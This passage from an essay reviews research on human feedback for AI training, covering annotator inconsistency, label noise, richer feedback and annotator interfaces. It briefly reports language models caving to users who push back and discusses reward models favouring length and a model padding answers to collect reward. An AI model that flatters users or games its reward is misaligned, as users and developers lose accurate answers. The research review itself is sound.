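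*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their selection, and they had to justify the choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91 per cent went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

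The result isn't direct evidence that preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps an annotator's choices in ordinary RLHF, and most annotators never have to explain them. In 34.5 per cent of the swapped cases, the explanation still fitted the answer the person originally chose, so many people seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing the swap. Only 21 per cent of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Most of the rest were too vague to classify, such as "good response". The page also showed one answer at a time, which made the swap harder to spot.

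The experiment casts doubt on using written explanations to check labels. Stiennon and colleagues learned something useful by reading their annotators' reasons, but an annotator can apparently give a sensible reason for a choice they never made.

Language models had a different weakness, which was giving in when a user disagreed with them. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected the mistake, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when a user correctly stated the model's choice and then said that the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time. The second test covered only 13 models because an error had spoiled it for the other two.

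### Asking again three days later

A better test of stability is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time overall, 73.9 per cent when they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had found it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

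Agreement of 68 per cent sounds bad, given that coin flips would produce 50. But suppose someone leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it with probability $p$ each time. Their two choices will match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So the result is what you would expect from people who choose the answer they favour four times out of five. The Bradley-Terry model can use choices like these, and interprets an 80 per cent preference as a score difference of about 1.4. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did better when they kept the low-confidence labels, which also suggests that hesitant choices contain information.

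The same 68 per cent could come from someone who has a fixed opinion on 36 per cent of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since all three choices would match 52 per cent of the time in both. After four rounds, the expected rates at which all the choices match differ only slightly (41 per cent against 44). In practice, a developer would need to look at what the inconsistent choices are about.

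### Opinions formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations don't express a preference at all. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question again much later, many gave answers only weakly related to their first ones. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

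Ghafouri and colleagues found that people in existing datasets sometimes gave identical text very different ratings. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They suggest that the first person had no opinion, while the second may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the next. Of 44 cases in which somebody's ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points, they judged 25 to be like the first and 14 like the second. They picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

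In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7 per cent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

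That is a big change from a cleaning step that looks routine, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary, and will also give high harm ratings. Removing inconsistent people might therefore keep those who find almost everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The ratings are also on a 100-point scale, which people use erratically, as OpenAI found in 2019 with a 10-point scale.

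They accept the reply that varying choices can express weak preferences, and agree that training on a choice someone makes in 75 per cent of contexts can be defensible. But they object to treating every variation this way. Random picks only add noise, whereas an effect of wording or question order is a shared error, which more labels won't remove.

### The effect of the questionnaire

Screen design can have this kind of effect. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five ways of labelling the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. People who saw both questions on one screen labelled 26.8 per cent of the tweets as hate speech. The figure was 33.5 per cent among those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and others,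 people labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second.

Neither experiment involved preferences between chatbot answers. When annotators compare two chatbot answers, a developer can cancel out any habit of picking the left-hand one by shuffling the sides. A layout that everyone sees is harder to correct for, because it affects every label.

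Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate answers from Anthropic's RLHF dataset one at a time and, on a separate occasion, choose between them in pairs. The two methods gave the same result (A, B or no preference) 60 per cent of the time. Outright reversals made up only 12 per cent, and the rest involved a tie in one format but not the other. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59 per cent of the time, so changing the question format altered a student's apparent preference about as often as asking a different student did.

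Which examples were difficult also depended on the format. Only about a quarter of the examples that badly divided the students in one format did so in the other. A developer who discards "ambiguous" examples may be discarding some that were ambiguous only because of how the question was asked.

### How many wrong labels can a reward model take?

Wu also tested how much damage unreliable labels do. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's data, up to half, and trained two small reward models on the result. One measure of damage was the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. These swaps were in addition to any mistakes already in the data.

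Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were swapped, by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were swapped, and by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing, when half were swapped.

Random errors, like the guesses of tired annotators, shrink the gap between two scores more easily than they reverse it. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, swapping a fifth of the labels cuts the gap in log-odds from 2.2 to 1.05, but A still wins, so accuracy doesn't change.

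A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every score difference halved, the developer could halve $\tau$ and get exactly the same trained model. The damage comes from changes in how answers are ranked. With 30 per cent of the labels swapped at random, the reward model reversed its ranking of about a fifth of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell only slightly, so most of these reversals would not show up in the accuracy figure.

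Which labels were swapped also mattered. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score differences, 40 per cent of the smaller reward model's preferences reversed, compared with only 23 per cent when the swapped pairs were the 30 per cent with the largest differences. This is worrying because people are probably least consistent on close pairs. But the test probably overstates the danger, because it made every swapped label wrong, while inconsistent annotators would get some close pairs right.

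Noisy labels also made the length bias worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30 per cent of them were swapped. When the labels contain less information about quality, a reward model seems to rely more on whatever is easy to measure.

### Which fields had the warnings?

Earlier studies of people teaching machines hadn't documented the preferences for long, confident and agreeable answers, so these don't count as rediscoveries. Other fields had related findings. Hosking and colleagues cite sociolinguistic research showing that a speaker's style affects how trustworthy they seem, and crowdsourcing research showing that annotators take shortcuts. Kern and colleagues draw on decades of survey research about the wording and order of questions. Ghafouri and colleagues rely on survey research and psychology, and cite no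 work from interactive machine learning.

The newer work has a few links to the older field. Sharma and colleagues cite Lindner and El-Assady's paper on modelling human feedback. Wu relies mainly on psychology but cites a 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Stone and others for evidence that changes in wording or display affect annotators' preferences. So people who knew the earlier work gave at least this part of the problem some attention. But on the evidence here, a developer in 2019 would probably have learned more about these problems from a survey methodologist than from someone who had trained robots with rewards.

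The nearest precedent in interactive machine learning is a 2014 study by Kulesza, Amershi, Caruana and others of concept evolution, their term for how people's idea of a category changes as they label. Someone sorting web pages about gardening might decide what to do with pages about compost only after seeing several, and then want to change earlier labels. This could explain some of the inconsistency in preference data, for instance if an annotator gradually works out what "helpful" should mean, but it wouldn't explain why someone rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

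## What is lost when people may only rate or choose?

A preference label records which of two answers an annotator chose but not why. In the 2000s, researchers in interactive machine learning studied what people tell a learning system when the interface doesn't limit them, and whether the system can use that information.

### Pens and printouts

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails from the energy company Enron. A program had sorted the emails into four folders, such as Personal and Resume. Each printout included an explanation of the program's decision, which was either the rule it had followed, the words that had counted most, or a similar email. The students could write on the pages, cross things out and move the pages around a big table. The researchers asked them to think aloud and help make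 the program as accurate as possible.

The students made about 500 remarks that the researchers could classify. Of these, 161 suggested a change and another 100 criticised an explanation without suggesting one. The researchers counted 331 proposed changes in these remarks, and just over half were about which words the program should look at. Students also wanted to give a word more weight, treat a first and last name as a unit, or file a reply with the message it answered. One thought punctuation typos were a sign of a personal email.

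A corrected folder label conveys none of this. It tells the program that one email is personal, but not that typos were the clue.

The researchers had asked for feedback, so the study is better evidence of what people can say than of what they would volunteer. The explanations also influenced the answers, and the lists of words prompted 69 per cent of the comments about weights. The students were not always right, either. They disagreed with the program about 28 per cent of the emails, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the program had chosen the same folder as the email's original owner.

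### Comments that made the program worse

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two standard algorithms they had used could incorporate about 27 per cent of the suggestions fairly easily, and another 24 per cent if someone supplied common-sense knowledge about which words belong together. The rest needed new research. One student wanted an email filed under Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it, but the program had no information about who the chairman was.

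Even the usable comments didn't always help. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) turned the students' comments about words into constraints. The program ignored any word a student had crossed out, and it had to count a promoted word in favour of the folder the student had promoted it for. On 371 new emails, this version was less accurate than one that learned only from the students' corrected folders, by 5 per cent for comments on the word lists and about 3 per cent for comments on the similar emails. Students often promoted words that the program already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News. Some of the other constraints led the program to worse settings.

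A second method used each student's words to build a simple extra sorter, which put an unfiled email in the folder whose words it contained most often. The main program then added the most confidently sorted emails to its training data. When students had commented on word lists, this method beat folder corrections alone for 11 of the 13. When they had commented on similar emails, it did better in 7 of 12 cases, which could easily be chance. It helped most where the program did badly with corrections alone.

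The results were more erratic when people could change the keywords themselves and see the effect. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, analysed records from 30 people who had used an email program that let them do this. For 60 per cent of these people, keyword feedback made the program more accurate than folder choices alone did. Accuracy was 45 per cent higher in the best case and 47 per cent lower in the worst.

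In a 2011 study by Kulesza and colleagues, users could ask a text classifier why it made a decision. The classifier might show a bar graph in which the word "job" counted more towards news than towards résumés, and the user could correct it by adjusting the bars. Most participants made their classifier significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into obstacles. They had thousands of words to choose from, and changing the weight of one could alter the predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

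Users seem to find a smaller vocabulary for feedback easier to use. In 2011, Vig, Sen and Riedl let users of the film website MovieLens respond to a recommendation with requests such as "Like this, but less violent". The feature was liked by 89 per cent of users in the study, but that doesn't show whether the recommendations improved.

A developer who read all this in 2017 could reasonably have decided to stick with labels. People were willing to say more, but a program that treats an email as a collection of words can do little with a sentence explaining why its classification is wrong.

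### Happy faces for a drone

People teaching a whole task seem to want methods besides feedback. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) asked 12 people to teach a computer student to fly a simulated drone, find cargo boats and measure their radiation. A hidden person played the student, so it could follow almost anything. Teachers could demonstrate a procedure, label examples of an object, or give feedback by sending one to three happy or frowning faces.

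The faces were less popular than demonstrations or examples. Teachers sent 62.5 per cent of the faces in the last third of the session and 7.5 per cent in the first, but used the other two at a steady rate throughout. Kaochar and colleagues concluded that feedback was most useful for fine-tuning what the student had already learned in other ways. For their later paper, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), 44 people used the interface. Their teaching styles varied considerably, but nobody taught by feedback alone.

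InstructGPT's contractors also wrote answers before they ranked the model's, so RLHF pipelines do let people demonstrate answers as well as judge them. But the drone's teachers could switch methods whenever they liked. An annotator working on a ranking task can only rank an answer, even if they know exactly how to fix it.

The teachers also adapted to what they thought the student could understand. In a pilot study with a small robot, some teachers had a student that could send a few stock replies, such as "I didn't understand", while others had one that couldn't reply. Those with the silent student mostly walked it through the task step by step, as if they were programming it. Only five people took part, but the result suggests that a limited interface may affect what people try to say as well as what gets recorded. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, had used a button meant for rewards to give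 instructions.

### At most one bit

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If $p$ is the probability that the annotator picks answer A, the average information in the choice is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A choice between two answers carries one bit of information when both are equally likely to be picked, and less when one is easy to predict. Some of that information is noise. Suppose an annotator picks the answer they favour four times out of five, and that each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the favourite. Their choice then provides only $1 - H(0.8) \approx 0.28$ bits about which answer they favour, where $H$ is binary entropy.

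Ranking more answers helps, but the information gained grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six preference labels but carries at most 4.6 bits, because four answers can be put in only 24 orders. Some of the labels follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The bigger problem is that the label applies to the whole answer. Suppose someone asks when the Titanic sank and how many people survived. Answer A gives the right year, 1912, but says 1,500 people survived, which is roughly the number who died. Answer B gives the wrong year, 1913, but the right number of survivors, about 700. The annotator thinks the wrong year is the worse mistake and picks A.

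Suppose a simple reward model gives each of the four statements its own score, starting at zero, and adds up the scores in each answer. One step of Bradley-Terry training raises the score of every statement in the chosen answer by $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave that choice before the step, and lowers the score of every statement in the rejected answer by the same amount. Here $P$ is 0.5, so the true year and the false number of survivors in A both gain 0.5, and both statements in B lose 0.5.

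An answer that gets both facts right would now score 0, which is lower than A's score of 1 and the same as an answer that gets both wrong.

Suppose the annotator also corrects A by changing 1,500 to 700, and the developer adds a label ranking the corrected answer above A. Both versions contain the same year, so the year's score doesn't change. The model had given the corrected answer a 27 per cent chance of beating A, so the score for 700 rises by 0.73 and the score for 1,500 falls by the same amount.

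| Answer | Score after the choice | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts right | 0 | 0.73 |
| Right year, wrong number (A) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Wrong year, right number (B) | −1 | −0.27 |
| Both facts wrong | 0 | −0.73 |

One correction put all four answers in a sensible order. More comparisons could have done the same, as long as the two mistakes also appeared separately or in other combinations. That is why RLHF works with such crude labels. Real reward models also don't keep a separate score for each statement, and they may already encode when the Titanic sank. But if two features, such as thoroughness and length, nearly always appear together, even many choices may not separate their effects.

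### The effort of pointing

Richer feedback may be more informative, but it may also be harder to give. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2011), Knox and Stone noted that there were few if any guidelines about when one way of teaching is more suitable than another. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons directly compared four ways of teaching in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021).

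Half of their 144 participants dealt with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Everyone used all four methods:

- showing the right behaviour, by flying the lander or typing a caption
- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choosing the better of two flights or captions
- marking the best part of a flight, or the part of a photograph that best justified its caption.

Marking a part was the slowest way to give feedback, and participants rated it the most demanding and frustrating in both tasks. Showing what to do and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were generally the easiest. Choosing between two flights took longer than flying the lander or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and participants were less confident in their choices.

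The result for showing is surprising because Koppol and colleagues had expected more options to mean more effort, and showing offers by far the most. A comparison has two possible responses, while someone flying a lander with four controls for ten steps has $4^{10}$, or about a million, which is up to 20 bits. They suggest that people simply produce a flight or caption that seems right, without thinking through every possible one.

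An objective measure of mental effort partly conflicted with the participants' ratings. During the task, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were meant to indicate a heavy mental load. With the photographs, they reacted fastest while marking parts, the method they had called hardest. The researchers think this may be because the longer task gave participants more chances to respond to the circle.

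The study measured how people felt and how long they took, but not how good their feedback was or how much a learner would gain from it. Asking people to mark the best part of a flight is also odd, since there may not be one. An annotator who has just noticed a wrong number in an answer might find it easy to highlight.

Koppol and colleagues cite the 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, so their work continues the older line of research. The framework that Metz and colleagues published in 2024 also continues it. The framework classifies feedback along nine dimensions and proposes seven measures of its quality. One of its main points is that a type of feedback has to suit both the person giving it and the model learning from it.

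### Comments, highlights and edits

Language models removed one obstacle that Stumpf and colleagues faced, because a model that can read an email can also read a comment about it. Several groups have since trained models on more than people's choices.

Scheurer and colleagues began using written feedback in 2022. A person reads a model's summary and writes down what is wrong with it, and a language model uses the comment to rewrite the summary several times. The researchers then select the rewrite that best follows the comment and train the model to produce it. With only 100 written comments, they brought GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, followed the comments accurately, which helps explain why nobody had done this in 2009. In a larger study in 2023, they argued that comparisons convey limited information about what people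 want, but they got their best results by combining comparisons with written feedback.

Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark which parts of an answer were irrelevant or false and note what was missing. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem, and some of these scored the answer piece by piece instead of once at the end. In the Titanic example, the statement about the year could earn a reward while the statement about the survivors earned a penalty. On long answers to factual questions, this worked better than training on overall preferences. Scoring piece by piece could also bring back a version of the positive circuits problem, in which a model adds sentences to collect more reward, as an agent might repeat laps.

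For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers and then, in some cases, to improve the chosen one by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. This produced a ranking of three, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The first two may differ in only a few words, as in the Titanic correction, which makes it much clearer what was wrong. Many other things also contributed to Llama 3's overall quality, so that quality is weak evidence of how much the edits helped.

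NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project (2025) collected written feedback on answers, along with edits based on that feedback, and used both to train two extra models. When a user asks a question, one model drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it. The system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. Some of this performance may come simply from using more computing power on each answer.

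Users also give feedback without being asked, for example by writing "no, I meant the other file". Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using such follow-up messages and then learn from the rewrites. But Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) found that the content of these messages improved a model on short, purpose-written test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of the messages depended largely on the quality of the user's original request. If the request was vague, what the user wants may still be unclear even after a complaint.

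Rubrics have spread further than other alternatives to rating and choosing. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' reports that models trained with rubrics follow instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. Much of this work assumes that a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert.

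OpenAI had already given its annotators ways to express more than a choice, such as explanations and quality ratings, but it trained its reward models on the choices alone. All this is therefore only partly a rediscovery of what Stumpf and colleagues found in 2007.

### Fifty-one lawyers

An evaluator using a rubric judges each aspect of an answer separately, so a rubric should recover some of what a single choice leaves out. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a motion to dismiss. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by asking for more or less of qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. The lawyers either scored the versions against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

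Comparison, the simpler method, worked better than rubric scoring. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the higher-level version 66.9 per cent of the time. Rubric scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, which isn't much better than guessing. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score. On single criteria, versions from different levels got the same number of points about three quarters of the time, so much of the rubric scoring apparently went to things that didn't distinguish the versions.

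The researchers relate this to a long tradition in psychology and education, going back to Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. They don't cite the studies by Stumpf, Kulesza or Koppol.

Length complicates the result. The higher-level version was longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs, so someone who knew no law but always chose the longer version would have picked the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the pairs again, with the weaker version regenerated to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent version's share of wins fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

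Suppose that being longer helps a version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Call the effect of length $L$ and the effect of everything else $Q$, both in percentage points:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Then $L$ is 13.3 and $Q$ is 7.0, so about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If the same were true of all the comparisons, the 66.9 per cent would fall to about 56, hardly better than the rubrics' 54.2.

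That is only a rough comparison. The follow-up didn't include rubric scores, which may also depend on length. The share of the advantage that remains after accounting for length could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 57 per cent. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more, and the regenerated versions may really have improved. Still, the experiment's evidence that comparisons are faster is much stronger than its evidence that they are more accurate.

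Even whether comparing saves time depends on the task. Each lawyer who made comparisons saw the same three versions across all three pairs, so by the last pair they had already read both versions. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of versions. At the median speeds, scoring ten versions with a rubric would take 47 minutes and comparing every pair would take 86, although nobody has to compare every pair.

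There is also some doubt about the intended order that the lawyers were supposed to recover. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience agreed with it in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, while those with three years or less agreed in 74.6 per cent. The first group had only seven lawyers and the second only three, so the difference could be chance. But perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by length, or wanted something different from what the prompt had asked for.

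Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgment. A rubric that ranks versions poorly could still help in training if it reliably catches one serious fault, such as an invented case.

### When the extra time pays

At the speeds in the legal study, an annotator can complete about 31 comparisons or 13 rubric scores in an hour. To be worth the money, the average rubric score would have to give a model about two and a half times as much information as a comparison. It might for a long answer with several faults, but probably not for a short poem, where the developer mostly wants to know the annotator's overall impression.

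The case for richer feedback is strongest when there is little data. Students' comments helped the email sorter most when it had performed poorly with labels alone, and Scheurer and colleagues got good results with 100 comments. A developer with a few hundred hours of a specialist's time is in a similar position, but a million cheap comparisons may already include the mistakes in enough combinations for the reward model to tell them apart.

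It also depends on whether the annotator has something specific to say. Finding the mistake in the Titanic answer takes most of the effort, and an annotator who has found it needs only a few more seconds to change the number. Someone who just liked one answer better has no correction to make. If they have to give a reason anyway, they may make one up, as many people did in the choice-blindness experiment.

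This favours asking for a choice every time and making corrections optional, with enough paid time that annotators don't skip them to keep up their speed. The developer then couldn't assume that an uncorrected answer was right, since the annotator may have missed the mistake or not bothered to fix it.

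## Do people give better feedback when they can see what the model is doing?

The volunteers who first trained Sophie had to watch her move around the kitchen and guess what she had learned. An interface can also show a teacher the system's current prediction, its uncertainty, how it learns and what effect earlier feedback had. Researchers in interactive machine learning tried showing people all of these, which often changed their feedback, though not always for the better. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually see none of this information.

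### Where Sophie looked

According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page, these experiments were based on the idea that people change how they give rewards as they develop a mental model of the learner, so the learner should help them make that model accurate. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) tested this with an online version of the cake-baking game in which players could click on an object to suggest that Sophie use it next.

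For some players, Sophie also looked at objects before acting. Her algorithm found the actions it currently rated about equally good, and she turned for one second towards the object involved in each. She therefore looked around more when she had more good options.

Players who saw these glances timed their suggestions better. On average, 48 per cent of their suggestions came when Sophie had at least three equally good options, compared with 36 per cent for players who didn't see the glances. The rest came when she had only one or two options and needed little help. The share that came when she had three options or fewer, which also counts moments with exactly three, was 79 per cent for players who saw the glances and 85 per cent for those who didn't.

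Some of this effect may have come from timing rather than from what the glances revealed. Sophie took four seconds to look at four objects, so players had more time to click when she had more options. In the version without glances, she always paused for the same time. The statistical tests were also one-sided, and the rise from 36 to 48 per cent would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. The comparison covered only when people helped, so it doesn't show that Sophie learned faster.

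Thomaz also tested Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face. Eighteen people taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and looked confused when it hadn't understood. For the other half, it mostly looked straight ahead and revealed what it had learned only when someone asked.

The task took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 with the inexpressive one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.082). The gap was much clearer in sessions with at least two errors, which averaged 112 and 293 seconds. When there was at most one error, people were slightly faster without the expressions (82 seconds against 90). Judging from these averages, though, only four people had a session with two or more errors with the inexpressive robot.

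Seeing what the robot had understood seems to have helped mainly when something went wrong. If someone was about to name the blue button but noticed Leonardo still staring at the red one, they could quickly point to the red one and name that instead. Without this cue, people often discovered a mistake only when the robot acted on it. They also spent more time checking, asking it to point to a button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 with the cue.

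### A prediction without its uncertainty

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, varied what people saw when a system asked them for a label. The prompts differed in how much context they gave and how detailed it was. They could also include the system's prediction, its uncertainty, or a request for further feedback.

In two studies by Rosenthal and Dey, people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty. In one study, they labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted, and Rosenthal and Dey checked these answers against the strangers' own.

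It isn't obvious why leaving out the uncertainty would help. Perhaps people who know a system is unsure begin to doubt its correct predictions.

Li and colleagues later tried similar displays with people training a TAMER agent. In their 2013 study of 51 people, some trainers saw how uncertain the agent was and others saw how well it had been performing. Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display led to better agents. The researchers thought that people try to improve a number they can see, and may neglect everything else.

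Sophie's glances also revealed uncertainty, and they did seem to improve the help she got. But they had the added benefit of showing which objects she was choosing between, and the player could respond by clicking on one of them. With only a measure of uncertainty, a trainer can see that the learner needs help but not what kind.

Uncertainty may be more useful for choosing which items people should look at. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that combining a language model's labels with human ones reduced the need for experts to label satellite images, especially when the researchers used the model's stated uncertainty.

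### Fifteen extra minutes

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people train a system better when they know how it works. The researchers asked 62 people to use a personalised internet radio for at least two hours over five days. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer garage rock.

Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how the program worked, such as how it used the words in descriptions of artists to decide which artists were similar. Someone who knows this can work out that asking for "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than asking for "oldies", because a rarer word picks out fewer artists.

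The listeners who had the extra lesson did better on a test of how to get what they wanted from the radio, on both the first day and the fifth. Using the radio left the others' test scores about the same, but their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

It is much less clear that the lesson led to better radio stations. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the music. People whose understanding improved over the five days were more likely to say their effort had been worthwhile, but the improvement explained only 7 per cent of the variation between people, and its link with satisfaction was not quite statistically significant. The 2014 review overstates this result when it says that people were more satisfied the more they learned.

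Cause and effect may also have been reversed, with people understanding the system better because their adjustments happened to work. Kulesza and colleagues thought this less likely, since more adjustments were associated with better understanding only among people who had received the extra lesson.

### Smiling faces

People may also put in more effort when they can see that their feedback is useful. In *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution*, Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006) showed 160 MovieLens users 150 films they had probably seen, with up to three smiling faces beside each film. For most users, more faces meant that rating the film would do more to improve recommendations, and the researchers varied whose recommendations would improve. For a control group, the faces showed only how likely the user was to have seen the film.

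| What the faces stood for | Chance that a user rated a film |
|---|---|
| Benefit to fans of a genre the user liked | 15.8% |
| Benefit to all MovieLens users | 10.2% |
| Likelihood of having seen the film (control) | 7.4% |
| Benefit to the user | 7.2% |
| Benefit to fans of a genre the user disliked | 5.9% |

The effect of showing people that their ratings were useful therefore depended heavily on who benefited. People told that a rating would help them personally rated about as many films as the control group, although they were the keenest to keep the faces on the site. Rashid and colleagues suggested that these users had noticed their recommendations stop improving after a couple of hundred ratings, and so didn't believe the faces. The bottom row may just reflect that people have fewer opinions about films in genres they dislike.

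An earlier study of the same website, by Ling and others, found that emails explaining the value of contributions made people contribute less, perhaps because they resented the persuasion. The faces were subtler, but they still showed the predicted effect of a rating, not what a user's previous ratings had done. The study of the faces also counted ratings without checking how good they were, so it's a weak guide to paid annotators, who have to answer every question anyway.

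### What annotators see

The interface OpenAI published for InstructGPT showed annotators a prompt and the model's answers, with a rating scale, questions about specific problems and a place to rank the answers. It didn't show which model had written an answer, which answer the reward model preferred, or what the annotator's previous rankings had changed. The published descriptions of OpenAI's earlier projects don't mention showing annotators this information either.

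Anthropic's crowdworkers were more like Sophie's teachers, because they talked to models that the company retrained about once a week. They could have noticed that a model had improved, but they couldn't have known which of their choices, if any, had improved it. Chatbot Arena tells voters which two models they compared, but only after they vote.

There are good reasons to hide some of this. An annotator who knows that one answer comes from the newest model may judge it better because they expect it to be. Showing the reward model's choice could do more damage, and the damage would be easy to miss.

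Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time, an annotator working alone picks it 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that when the interface shows the reward model's choice, annotators accept it without reading the answers in 30 per cent of cases.

| | Choice hidden | Choice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 83% |
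| Reward model's mistakes that a label corrects | 80% | 56% |
| Labels that agree with the reward model | 74% | 82% |
| Pairs of annotators who agree | 68% | 73% |

The labels become more accurate on average, much as they did when Rosenthal and Dey showed people a prediction. But they become much less useful for correcting the reward model, which is a large part of what the developer is paying for. The usual checks all look better, though. The reward model seems to have improved by eight points even though it hasn't changed, and the annotators seem more reliable because they are copying from the same source.

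Showing annotators the effect of their past labels has a different risk. Someone who learns that last week's choices made the model too wordy may start picking the shorter answer every time, whether or not it is better. That annotator would be steering the model, as Sophie's teachers did, and this wouldn't be visible in the labels.

These arguments don't justify hiding how training works. A developer can explain that the reward model learns only from the rankings, or that a label applies to a whole answer, without revealing which answer to choose. Kulesza and colleagues gave their listeners a similar lesson, and this one would probably take about as long. It's unclear whether it would improve the labels, since the listeners' lesson didn't clearly improve their radio stations.

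### Critics for hire

As models have improved, annotators have found it harder to spot flaws in the models' answers. Developers have responded by giving annotators help from other models, or from another copy of the same model.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques helped them find ordinary mistakes as well as flaws in summaries that someone had written to mislead.

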